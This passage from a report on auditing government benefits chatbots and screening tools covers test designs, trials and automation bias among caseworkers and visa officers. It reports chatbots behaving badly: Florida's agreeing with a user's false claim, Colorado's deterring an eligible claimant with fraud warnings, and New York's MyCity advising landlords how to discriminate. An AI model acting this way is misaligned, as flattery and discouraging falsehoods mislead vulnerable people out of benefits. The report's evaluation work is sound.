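Five chatbots, in Florida, Indiana, Michigan, Mississippi and South Dakota, appeared to use generative AI to write their own answers. They did much better, so the researchers gave them a harder test of eleven questions. Indiana's and Mississippi's each got ten right, Florida's nine, Michigan's seven and South Dakota's three.

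Florida's only wrong answer was a false "not eligible". The state requires an applicant to have earned, over a set period, at least 1.5 times what she earned in her best quarter. The test claimant had earned $7,000 in total and $3,000 in her best quarter, so she needed a total of at least $4,500. The chatbot stated the rule correctly but concluded that $7,000 wasn't enough. A reviewer who checked only whether it cited the right rule would have marked the answer correct.

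Colorado's chatbot, one of the simpler ones, told the person who had quit over her health that people who leave voluntarily are generally disqualified. It added that quitting without good cause just to get benefits "qualifies as fraud, and could result in criminal penalties". Ho and his colleagues note that this could put people off, and it probably would. A test that counted only outright refusals would have missed the problem, because the chatbot never refused her outright.

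Eleven questions are too few to measure accuracy precisely. Even if they were a random sample of what people ask, ten right answers would be consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 59% to over 99%. The scores are also from July 2025, and chatbots can change. In August 2024, Indiana's chatbot gave the team a wrong earnings requirement that it later got right, and Nevada had a chatbot that has since disappeared.

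### Adapting the audit to a chatbot

A chatbot's answers can vary between conversations and may not contain a clear yes or no, so the test has to be bigger.

The auditor should ask each question many times, in a new conversation each time and on different days. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells Carol she isn't eligible in one conversation out of ten. An auditor who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the problem. After 20 tries the chance of missing it falls to about 12%, and after 30 to about 4%. So after 30 correct answers in a row, the auditor can conclude that the chatbot's error rate on that question is probably below 10%, but not that the chatbot is safe.

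The auditor should also ask the question the way people ask it. Each test household needs at least two versions, one with every relevant fact and one with only what the person would think to mention. Carol's short version gives her income but not her age. The tool should usually respond to the short version by asking another question, which chatbots seem to be bad at. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on medical questions, revealing the patient's details a little at a time. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 33.5% of the time, even with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

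After a discouraging answer, the tester should continue the conversation. She can mention that she is 67 and see whether the chatbot corrects itself, or ask whether there is any point in applying. A confident false statement is also worth trying. Ho and his colleagues told the chatbots that people who quit because they dislike their job can still claim benefits, and asked them to agree. Four of the five generative chatbots corrected this, but Florida's thanked the user and asked what else it could help with.

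Testers should repeat the test for every household in each language the service offers, using questions written by a fluent speaker. Translations can hide differences in what the tool can do. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), found that people using the English version of an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chatbot could type in a question, while people using the Spanish version could only choose from a menu.

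Then somebody has to decide what each reply amounts to. A set of codes for replies to Carol, who is eligible, might look like this:

| Code | Invented reply | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages | "You may qualify. Here is the application." | Correct |
| Asks | "Is anyone in your household 60 or over?" | Correct if the next reply is |
| Informs | "SNAP helps people on low incomes buy food." | Unhelpful |
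| Discourages | "Your income looks high, and false claims are a crime." | As a false "not eligible", but also report it separately |
| Refuses | "You are not eligible." | False "not eligible" |
| Fails | "Sorry, I didn't get that." | Failure |

Coders should judge what an ordinary reader would take the reply to mean, which may differ from the literal meaning of each sentence. They should not know whether the test household is eligible, because they would then tend to interpret vague replies to match the right answer.

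Another language model can do most of the coding if people check a sample. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had a model sort free-text medical advice by urgency, and two people independently coded 240 of the same replies. The people agreed with the model about 82% of the time and with each other about 83% of the time, so the model did roughly as well as a second person. A disagreement rate of about 18% is still high, so someone should look at borderline replies individually.

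Forty households, two versions of each question, two languages and 20 runs come to 3,200 conversations, before any follow-ups. Software can hold them cheaply, but writing the households and the key takes a lot of work. *LLMs in social services* (2026) could provide some material, as it includes 770 difficult but realistic questions of the kind that caseworkers get about programmes such as SNAP. Because the questions are multiple choice, they test whether a model gives correct answers about the rules, but won't show whether it puts people off.

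### What happens after a bad result

TIGTA tested the IRS chatbot in March 2025. The chatbot mostly deals with people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. Its answers are prewritten, so the results are weak evidence about generative AI. The inspectors followed 206 routes through its menus and found that 29 led to a poor response, such as a broken link or a form without instructions. Typing worked much worse, with the chatbot failing to recognise or adequately answer 44 of the 53 words and questions they entered. Some entries returned programming code.

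At the end of a chat, the chatbot asked whether the information had been helpful and thanked users with the message "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." When TIGTA asked for the results, officials said they neither collected nor reviewed them.

Chatbot users could move on to a live chat with an employee, and the records of those chats show the risk of relying on statistics instead of testing. Staff filed a chat under "resolved or deflected" whether they had answered the question or sent the person to another part of the IRS. The IRS left people who gave up before reaching anyone out of its count. After adding them back, TIGTA counted 54% of chats in 2023 and 2024 as unresolved, though it warned that the data were unreliable. One report, for example, showed an employee handling 603 chats at once.

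The IRS says it has since fixed the links and the inadequate answers, and has asked its vendor to let Spanish speakers type questions. TIGTA (2026) still listed the recommendation as open in June 2026.

New York City took longer to act on its MyCity chatbot, which it launched in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules. Two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it the next year. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*, the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, which are federal help with rent, and told businesses that they could take their workers' tips. A satisfaction survey of the chatbot's users would have missed a tenant who lost an apartment because of its advice to landlords, since she would never have used it herself.

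The city kept the chatbot running. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner whose department helped build the chatbot, as saying "That can't happen to government" when discussing an airline's chatbot that had given a customer wrong advice.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called MyCity's chatbot "functionally unusable" and cited its $500,000 cost as an example of waste, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). On 30 January the city had no date for taking it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). VICE reports that Mamdani has now discontinued it. He announced its end nearly two years after the tests, and gave a largely financial reason. An agency would do better to decide, before testing a tool, what result would make it switch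 the tool off.

### Comparing the tool with people

A chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong may still be better than the agency's phone staff. To find out, the agency needs to test its staff too, usually by mystery shopping, in which testers pose as members of the public and ask set questions.

TIGTA does this at IRS offices. CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* reports that inspectors asked staff one of three tax questions on each visit. On 20 visits they got a wrong answer to a question about recovering a refund that had gone towards a spouse's old tax debt. This doesn't give an error rate, because the inspectors didn't ask that question every time. They also found that security guards refused to let them in nine times and that two offices had closed unexpectedly, which a test of answers alone would miss.

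The IRS has checked its phone advice for decades, and Ho and his colleagues use this example to show that regular testing is practical. In 1987 the help line gave wrong or incomplete answers 38% of the time. By 2008 the figure was 9%, but people were waiting longer and more of them couldn't get through. In 2023 reviewers checked a random sample of recorded calls and found that 91.4% of answers about tax law were accurate.

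No comparable public figures exist for the call centres that handle SNAP or unemployment claims. New staff often answer those phones as training, so their accuracy may not be high. To compare the tool with the staff fairly, an agency should give both the same test households. Real users may save their difficult questions for a person, which would make the staff look worse than they are.

Mystery shoppers should stop before they file anything, and they shouldn't tie up a busy phone line. In Missouri, where software was cutting callers off by early afternoon, every test call could have taken an applicant's place in the queue.

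### When the answer depends on who seems to be asking

So far the test households differ only in facts that matter to the law. A chatbot might also respond to things that shouldn't matter, such as how a person writes. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested this with questions about benefits, medicine, law, politics and pay.

The researchers took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose gender, ethnicity and age were on record. They added a new question to the end of each conversation, as if the same person had asked it. The benefits questions covered 50 US programmes, with two questions for each, one where the right answer was yes and one where it was no. Each question contained all the facts needed to decide. Its wording was the same every time, so any difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation.

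They ran this on two models that anyone can download, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion), and measured how likely each was to answer yes. Both were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they were eligible, although the rules did not depend on gender. The average gap was small, about a percentage point or two where a model was evenly split between yes and no.

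A gap that small would rarely change the answer for any one person, but it could still lead a national service that answers millions of questions to turn away a noticeable number of women. The models also gave significantly different answers to people of different ethnicities on individual questions, and Qwen3 did so more often than Llama 3. But Kearney and colleagues counted a difference as significant if it would arise by chance less than one time in 20, so with 100 questions a handful would appear significant by chance alone.

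The experiment measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. A model that told everyone they were ineligible would have scored perfectly, and so would Pennsylvania's child care screener. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of writing style, because some people may have stated their gender or ethnicity in the earlier conversation. Many of those conversations were also about values or controversial subjects, which the people collecting them had asked for.

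Both models are also well behind the ones that public bodies can now buy, so the Gemini and Grok models behind America.gov may or may not have the same bias. An auditor who already has test households and an answer key can find out fairly cheaply by having people of different ages and backgrounds write Carol's question in their own words. Because Carol's entitlement is known, this would measure both consistency and correctness.

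### Choosing which mistakes to make

A tool that rarely says "not eligible" will turn away few eligible people, but it will cause more wasted applications.

If the agency can say how much worse a lost claim is than a wasted application, simple arithmetic gives the point at which the tool should stop encouraging people. Call the harm of a lost claim L, the harm of a wasted application W, and the chance that this person is eligible p. Discouraging her risks a harm of p × L, and encouraging her risks (1 − p) × W. The tool should encourage her whenever the first is bigger, which works out as

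p > W / (W + L)

If a lost claim is 20 times as bad as a wasted application, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5%. The tool should discourage people only if they have less than a 5% chance of being eligible. If a lost claim is five times as bad, the cut-off rises to about 17%.

In this invented example, 400 of the 1,000 users are eligible. The last two columns give the total harm, counted in wasted applications.

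| The tool encourages people whose chance is above | Eligible people it discourages | Ineligible people it encourages | Harm if L = 20 × W | Harm if L = 5 × W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 50 | 1,250 | 350 |
| 20% | 25 | 140 | 640 | 265 |
| 5% | 8 | 300 | 460 | 340 |
| 0% (everyone) | 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

At 50% the tool makes the fewest mistakes, 110, so that setting would look best in a report on accuracy. But it is the worst of the four choices if lost claims are 20 times as bad. Telling everyone to apply isn't the best choice in either case.

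The sums assume that people do what the tool suggests, which needs a separate test. They also leave out the effect of wasted applications on the queue, so an office already overwhelmed should give W a higher value. Escher and Banovic favour leaning towards "eligible", but add that a refusal after a long and intrusive application can be hard on someone who came close to qualifying, and that stories of rich people getting benefits can turn the public against a programme.

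A chatbot has no 5% threshold to set, so its instructions have to control when it suggests that someone is ineligible. Making it ask about age, disability and medical costs first can reduce both errors. Once Carol has given her age, the tool doesn't have to rely on an assumption about it, or send every pensioner with a high income to the form just in case.

### What medical chatbots show about the trade-off

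Benefits agencies have published almost nothing on how their chatbots balance these errors, but researchers have studied the same problem in medicine. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots 112 invented psychiatric cases and asked how soon each person needed care, from routine follow-up to immediate help. The chatbots underrated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and in all 23 they still recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. In 763 of their 786 total mistakes, they rated the case as too urgent. When someone needed care within a week, they chose the right level only about a fifth of the time.

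These chatbots missed few emergencies but alarmed many people who could have waited. A benefits agency would be making the same trade-off at the 5% setting, and it may well be the right one. The 5.5% figure is fairly uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.8% to 15.9%. It also comes from an easy version of the task, because each chatbot got all the relevant facts in a single message.

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, did much worse in a 2026 study cited by Hua and colleagues. It underrated 51.6% of clear emergencies and overrated 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. The two studies used different cases and instructions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But ChatGPT Health's results show that a tool can make both errors often, so an agency that finds many wasted applications can't assume that its tool is catching nearly everyone who is eligible.

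The medical studies can't show in which direction a benefits chatbot will err. Developers have obvious reasons to make a chatbot careful about suicide and chest pain, and less reason to do so for food stamps. Florida's chatbot made an error in the wrong direction on simple arithmetic.

Medical urgency is also a matter of degree and of professional judgement. When Weilnhammer's team asked 50 clinicians to rate the same cases, any two clinicians agreed on a case only 63% of the time, so some of the chatbot answers counted as mistakes were ones a reasonable doctor might have given. The law usually settles whether Carol qualifies for SNAP, and if she does, a chatbot that says she doesn't is wrong. This makes a benefits tool easier to mark than a medical one.

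In another respect, a benefits tool is harder to check than a medical chatbot. A patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may get worse and go to a hospital, where somebody might ask why she waited. If Carol is wrongly told that she can't get SNAP, she keeps running out of food money in the third week of the month. The agency hears mainly about the ineligible people who applied, so adjusting the tool in response will gradually make it stricter unless the agency keeps testing it with people it knows to be eligible.

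## Testing whether applicants follow the advice

A wrong answer prevents a claim only if it changes what the person does. Carol might read that her income looks too high and apply anyway because a neighbour with a similar pension gets SNAP, or she might close the page and never apply. An audit of the tool's answers would record the same false "not eligible" in both cases, so the agency also has to find out whether people go on to apply.

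### Following people after the answer

The simplest way is to ask the people who used the tool. It can invite them to leave a phone number, and a researcher can call a few weeks later to ask what they took the answer to mean and whether they applied. Only a conversation like this will reveal people's reasons. But the calls can overstate how many people applied, because someone who took the tool's answer as final has little reason to discuss it with a researcher. Suppose 1,000 people get a discouraging answer, 200 of them pick up the phone, and 80 of those say they have applied. That is 40% of the people who picked up, but only 8% of the whole group if nobody else applied.

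With a user's consent, the agency can record her name and date of birth and later look for a matching application, even if she doesn't answer a follow-up call. This also finds people who applied on paper or by phone, whom a count of clicks on the online form would miss. A service that doesn't keep conversations can still do this if it stores the type of answer each consenting user received and the date.

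But records don't show why people failed to apply. People who get a "no" will apply less often than those who get a "yes" even if nobody believes the tool, because more of them are ineligible. A randomised trial solves this by showing each person a version of the answer chosen at random. The groups are then alike on average in income, age and determination, so a clear difference in applications must come from the answer.

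Researchers can compare how applicants respond to different answers that are all true, or ask volunteers to judge an invented person's case. No agency may run the more obvious trial, which would give some eligible people a false "no" and count how many gave up, because nobody should go without food money for the sake of a study.

They can also learn from mistakes the agency has corrected. Pennsylvania's screener wrongly counted teenagers' wages as family income. Suppose that after a correction, applications from families with a working teenager rose from 100 a month to 130, while those from similar families without one stayed level. The error would then probably have been preventing about 30 applications a month. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because something else might have changed for the same families at the same time.

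### A letter to 30,000 older Pennsylvanians

The best trial of how eligibility information affects SNAP claims took place in Pennsylvania in 2016. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 people aged 60 and over who had Medicaid but not SNAP, and so probably qualified, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group was sent nothing. The second got a letter from the head of the state's human services department that began "Good news! You may qualify for help paying for groceries" and gave a number to call, with a reminder postcard eight weeks later if they hadn't called. The third got almost the same letter and postcard, but with the number of a charity, Benefits Data Trust, whose staff filled in the application with callers and helped with the documents.

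The researchers tracked the calls and used state records to see who applied and who got SNAP within nine months.

| | No contact | Letter | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number | – | about 29% | 30% |
| Applied | 7.7% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Got SNAP | 5.8% | 10.5% | 17.6% |

The letter nearly doubled the number of people who applied, although it said only that they "may" qualify. About the same share of people called in both groups that got letters, so the difference in applications between those groups arose after the call. With the charity's help, 60% of callers applied, compared with 31% of callers who reached the state's ordinary line. Many people evidently believed the letter but still didn't manage to apply.

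The trial also gives a rough idea of how many claims a bad answer could lose. Out of 1,000 people like these, 58 got SNAP without any contact and 105 got it after a letter. A tool that discouraged all of them from applying would lose 58 claims compared with no contact, and 105 compared with a decent letter. People who open a benefits chatbot are already interested, so more of them would have applied and a bad answer could lose more claims. That part is a guess, because nobody in Pennsylvania got a discouraging letter.

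Giving the letter the language and graphics of credit card offers made little difference, as did describing the likely benefit differently. But leaving out the postcard reduced the letter's effect by about a fifth, presumably because some people forgot. Reminders matter later in a claim too. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, cite an experiment in Boulder County, Colorado, where people who got text messages about flexible SNAP interviews were 10% more likely to complete one than people who got reminders by post.

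People who applied because of the Pennsylvania letters were, on average, less needy than those who applied unprompted. They qualified for smaller benefits and had been less ill. People who never called looked needier than those who did. A better answer can therefore raise take-up without reaching the people who would gain most.

### Why an accurate model did not make its users accurate

A letter gives everyone the same information, but what someone learns from a chatbot also depends on what she tells it and which part of the reply she remembers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led trial, measured how much this matters.

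Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in the scenarios, say what they would do, and name the conditions they had in mind. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

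When researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right response no more often than the control group, and named a relevant condition less often.

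The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, people often left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the person never supplied the rest. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations. Second, users were barely better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.2 per conversation, with about a third correct. One person explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

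Carol's question about SNAP could go wrong in both places. She may not mention her age. Or the chatbot may give a reply that an auditor would mark correct, with age listed fourth among six exceptions, but she may stop reading after the opening line about the income limit.

The usual shortcuts for testing would have missed the problem. Some models scored over 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results on a given scenario poorly predicted how real people would do on it. Running thousands of automated test conversations is still a good way to find wrong answers, but it can't show how a tired person would understand a correct answer.

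The trial ran in late 2024, and current models know far more medicine, but the researchers expressly left open whether users of newer models do better. A model that reliably asked for missing facts would fix the first problem, but the models Hua and colleagues tested usually didn't ask when they should have. Benefits questions may also be easier for users, because they usually involve one programme rather than several possible diseases. An agency can test this cheaply by giving volunteers a card with Carol's circumstances, letting them use the tool, and asking them whether she should apply.

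### Relying on official answers

Officials who run these tools sometimes doubt that anyone relies on them. For *Automated Agencies* (2023), the American law professors Blank and Osofsky conducted ten interviews with federal officials about chatbots and question-and-answer tools for tax, immigration and student aid. Some officials argued that the tools gave only general information, and that people took a legal position later, when they filled in a form. Another thought that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because lawyers had approved it all.

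Blank and Osofsky reply that most people have no lawyer to consult, so the official explanation is "practically binding" on them. It is also simpler than the law. *Simplexity* (2025), their chapter named after their term for this practice, defines it as presenting the law clearly and simply without pointing out or reducing its complexity. Officials feel pressure to do this, and leave out the exceptions first, because, as one told them, "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content".

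For example, a student's parents use the tax agency's Interactive Tax Assistant to find out whether her swimming scholarship is taxable. They have to enter how much of it was payment for services she had to perform. She has to swim in meets and may have to help with fundraising, so they answer "All", and the tool classifies the scholarship as taxable. But under one of the agency's own rulings, an athletic scholarship isn't taxable if the college would keep paying it to a student who could no longer compete, and the tool's questions don't cover that. If the parents follow its answer, they may pay tax they don't owe, and the government has no reason to correct them.

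Blank and Osofsky give a strong account of what happens if people follow the advice, but they don't measure how many do, because they interviewed officials and not users. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*. They interviewed ten people who had dealt with SNAP in the previous two years and had at least one rejection. Each tried a chatbot built on GPT-4o and a state policy manual. The chatbot carried explicit warnings that it could be wrong, and the interviewers stressed this too, but five of the ten accepted its answers without wanting to check them.

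We can't estimate how often applicants follow a chatbot's advice from ten people recruited from a Reddit forum. Nine of them had a university degree, and they rated their own digital skills highly, so they were probably better placed than most applicants to question a chatbot. They were also trying it out in an interview, with no claim at stake. The people who did want to check had sensible plans, such as finding the official website and calling the SNAP office "just to double-check", though in Missouri that call could have ended in a recorded message.

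### Do disclaimers help?

Agencies tend to answer worries about reliance with a disclaimer. Blank and Osofsky found that disclaimers were often missing or inadequate, and they recommend clearer ones telling people that they can't hold the agency to the tool's answer in a later dispute. Such a warning is useful to someone about to claim a doubtful deduction, but it doesn't help Carol, who was told "no" and has no wish to hold the agency to that answer.

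Evidence on whether disclaimers change what people believe is limited. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated short passages of advice under different disclaimer conditions. Across 378 ratings, trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and the study concludes that people generally found the advice credible whatever the disclaimer. They rated the disclaimers' influence on them at an average of 3.25 out of 5, with a wide spread. Those averages pool all the conditions, so they can't show how far any one disclaimer lowered trust. The study also measured opinions, not whether people applied for help, and a person can distrust an answer and still not apply.

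For *Disclaimers*, Emily Cauble, a tax law professor, asked over 2,000 people about invented taxpayers whom official guidance had misled. About half wrongly thought that someone who had paid too much because of bad guidance would get extra time to correct her return. The figures were 48% and 56% in two scenarios where the guidance came from the Interactive Tax Assistant, whose answers carry a disclaimer, and 49% and 60% where it came from official publications, many of which carry none. The disclaimer doesn't seem to have made much difference. One person who had read it asked, "If they're not responsible for the advice they provide what's the point?" A plain disclaimer might do better, though, since this one refers to "section 6404(f) of the Internal Revenue Code" and would baffle almost anyone.

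The content of the guidance had a larger effect. One scenario concerned a man with breathing problems who left a smoky city on his doctor's advice and wondered whether he could deduct the cost of the trip. The law is unclear. In Cauble (2025), *Exceptional Cases*, 77% of people who read the official publication concluded that he could not, compared with 53% of those who answered the online tool's questions. The publication includes a discouraging sentence about trips for "general improvement of health", and some users of the tool never reach that sentence. Adding detail can put people off as well as protect them, so an agency can't assume that a longer, more careful answer is safer.

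This need not conflict with the Pennsylvania study, where the style of the letter hardly mattered. The Pennsylvania letters all carried the same encouraging message, while Cauble compared texts that differed in substance and recorded what people concluded instead of what they did. Neither study tested a benefits tool that is unsure of the answer, though this is common and is when the agency has the most freedom over the wording.

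### A trial of three wordings

Suppose the tool has asked Carol everything it can, but her prescription costs vary and it can't tell whether she will pass the second income test. It could put this in at least three ways:

| Wording | What she might do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| "You do not qualify" | Give up, although she may be eligible | With invented cases only |
| "You may not qualify" | Read it as a polite no | With real users |
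| "You can still apply, and this is how" | Apply, perhaps for nothing | With real users |

"You do not qualify" should not be tested on real users, because it is unverified and will be false for some of them. If a live tool already shows this message in uncertain cases, the agency should change it now and compare the records from before and after. The other two wordings are both true, and it isn't obvious which is better, since the more encouraging one will also bring in people who don't qualify.

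The trial would include users whose eligibility the tool can't determine. Before these users see an answer, researchers would ask for their consent to a records check and then randomly assign each person one of the two wordings. Both pages should include the usual link to the application form so that everyone can still apply.

The main outcome should be whether the person gets SNAP within nine months, the period Finkelstein and Notowidigdo used. Clicks and stated intentions are quicker to collect, but many people who called in Pennsylvania never applied. The agency should also record the date of each application and the reason for each refusal. The date matters because someone who reads "may not" and applies four months later loses four months of benefits, though she can still enroll. The reason matters because good wording could appear ineffective if the people it encouraged to apply were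 then refused because they didn't get an interview, as happened to many applicants in Missouri.

The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth finding. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who get SNAP after each wording, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 12% at the usual 5% significance level, the agency needs about 3,850 people in each group, or 7,700 in all. To detect a difference between 10% and 15%, it needs about 690 in each group. If it wants a separate answer for people over 60 or for Spanish speakers, it needs that many of them as well. A large state could probably recruit 7,700 people in a few months, but a county might have to join with others.

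Here is how an invented result might look, with 4,000 people in each group:

| | Applied | Got SNAP | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You may not qualify" | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| "You can still apply, and this is how" | 900 | 500 | 400 |

Random assignment made the groups alike, so about 100 people missed out on their benefit because of the more cautious wording. The agency can know this without working out whether everyone who stayed away was eligible. The more encouraging wording also led to 200 more refusals, or two for each extra person who got help. An agency that considers a lost claim five times as bad as a wasted application should switch to the more encouraging wording.

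Researchers should wait until the nine months are over to make follow-up calls, or call only a small random sample earlier and analyse it separately. A call in the third week would remind people to apply, as the Pennsylvania postcard did, and could hide the difference between the wordings' effects.

To test the remaining wording, "You do not qualify", the agency can pay volunteers who resemble its claimants to read about an invented person, show each of them one of the three wordings, and ask whether that person should apply. Groups of about 175 were enough for Cauble to detect a gap of 24 percentage points. What volunteers say about an invented person may differ from what they would do themselves, but the agency can check for this because two of the wordings appear in both studies. If the volunteers react to those two much as real users did, their reaction to "You do not qualify" is worth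 taking seriously. If they don't, the agency still won't know how many claims that wording deters, and it will have to estimate the number from its records.

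## Testing whether officials follow the sorting

If software marks Carol's SNAP file as likely to contain an error, she sees no message, and the mark can affect her only by changing what her caseworker does. The counterfactual test applies to caseworkers too. But they have training, managers and daily targets, so they might follow the software for several reasons, and they have more grounds than Carol does for ignoring it.

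### Errors in the cockpit

Research on automation bias began with pilots. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and made some of the automatic systems fail. The pilots missed about half the failures that the computer did not announce. When the computer falsely reported an engine fire, the pilots who saw the message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many of them later remembered signs of fire that the simulator had not displayed.

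An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, while an error of commission is following the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simplified flying task. All the students had gauges they knew to be accurate, and half also had a computer aid that announced when something needed attention. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students who had it followed the instruction about 65% of the time.

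In a benefits office, a caseworker makes an error of omission if she overlooks Carol's prescription costs because the software didn't flag them. She makes an error of commission if she refuses Carol because of a fraud flag, even though Carol's payslips are in order. An office that reviews only flagged files will never find the errors of omission.

In a later experiment by the same team, students made fewer of both kinds of error when they expected to be held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. Holding them accountable for speed didn't help, which is a bad sign for offices that judge staff mainly by how many files they process.

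An official may follow a machine's rating without trusting it. She may have only six minutes for the file. Her office may require a manager's approval to go against the rating or, as some Robodebt staff reported, forbid her to correct it at all. She may also want to avoid blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky released more defendants when an official recommendation favoured leniency. Albright attributes this to judges getting less of the blame for a release that goes wrong if the recommendation supported it.

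These causes need different remedies. Training about automation bias might help officials who trust the tool too much, but it won't give them more time.

### Red, amber and green

The best-documented case involves visas. In 2015 Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, began using a "streaming tool" that rated each application green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk, using factors such as nationality, age, occupation, travel history and records of past immigration abuses. An officer then read the application and granted or refused the visa. Formally, this was much like a benefits office where software sorts claims and caseworkers decide them.

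David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined the tool twice. Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, gives these figures for visitor visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017:

| Rating | Applications | Decisions expected per officer per day | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 75 | 3.6% |
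| Amber | 3,662 | 35 | 18.9% |
| Red | 6,421 | 25 | 51.4% |

In a working day of a little over seven hours, an officer had less than six minutes for a green application, about 12 for an amber one and about 17 for a red one. Amber and red applications also got more checks, such as phone calls to employers. In Istanbul, officers averaged 137 decisions a day in the busiest period, about one every three minutes.

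Officers refused red applications about 14 times as often as green ones, but this doesn't measure the effect of the colour. The tool was supposed to put weaker applications in the red group, and extra checks, such as ringing an employer, turn up more reasons to refuse. A red rating didn't make refusal automatic, since officers granted nearly half of the red applications. Among people applying to settle in Britain, officers in Croydon refused 28% of the reds and 37.5% of the ambers, the opposite of what the ratings would predict.

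Officers who went against the colour made work for managers, though, because managers' quality checks concentrated on green applications that officers refused and red ones that they granted. Officers made over 3,600 such decisions in those two months, or about 18 per working day for each of the five managers. The required checks left out green applications that officers granted, which were most of the total.

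Bolt therefore warned that the tool could become a "de facto decision-making tool". He was particularly worried about confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that supports the rating and overlook evidence against it. Managers told his inspectors that the colour was only an indicator of risk. But when the inspectors disputed some decisions, managers appeared to use the colour to justify them.

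Staff also described a time when somebody temporarily deleted one question from the tool and some normally green applications came out amber. This was almost an experiment, because the applicants were no riskier than before. The inspectors learned that the change had caused extra work. If the office had also compared refusals before, during and after the deletion, it would have had a fair estimate of how an amber label affected a normally green applicant's chance of refusal.

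The Home Office rejected Bolt's conclusion, replying that officers had to assess every application against the immigration rules, whatever its colour. It added that a new system of checks, introduced that April, included a daily random sample that would cover green applications officers had granted. The random sample was an improvement, but the rest of the reply describes what officers were supposed to do. It doesn't address Bolt's concern about what they did when they had six minutes to decide an application labelled green.

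He returned to the subject in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020). For visitors from Africa, officers were now granting 99.5% of green applications and 55% of red ones. Bolt watched an officer grant two linked red applications after satisfying himself about the applicants' jobs, income and reasons for travelling. His inspectors were confident that officers didn't refuse red applications automatically, but less sure that they were considering every green application on its merits.

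By then an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one if no checks or adverse information had come up. According to the instructions, "Green cases should normally fall to be issued". Offices were not to set an expected grant rate for each colour, because that might bias people, but they could agree "tolerance levels", which an officer could easily have mistaken for the same thing. Some staff worried that colleagues relied on the tool too much and were losing the ability to judge risk for themselves.

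In early 2020 two campaign groups, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, took the Home Office to court, arguing that the tool discriminated by race and contained feedback loops. In such a loop, officers might refuse more people from one country because the tool rated them red. Those refusals would go into the data, and the next version of the tool would rate people from that country as riskier still, partly because of the earlier red ratings. The Home Office suspended the tool on 6 August 2020, before any judge had ruled on these arguments.

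### "Complex" and "non-complex"

The replacement sorts applications by complexity. At first, staff checked each application by hand against four criteria, such as whether the trip would cost no more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income. Applications that met at least three counted as "non-complex" and went to a junior officer, and the rest went to a more senior one. In late 2021 the Home Office automated part of the process and began considering nationality again, using a list approved by ministers. It called the result the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS).

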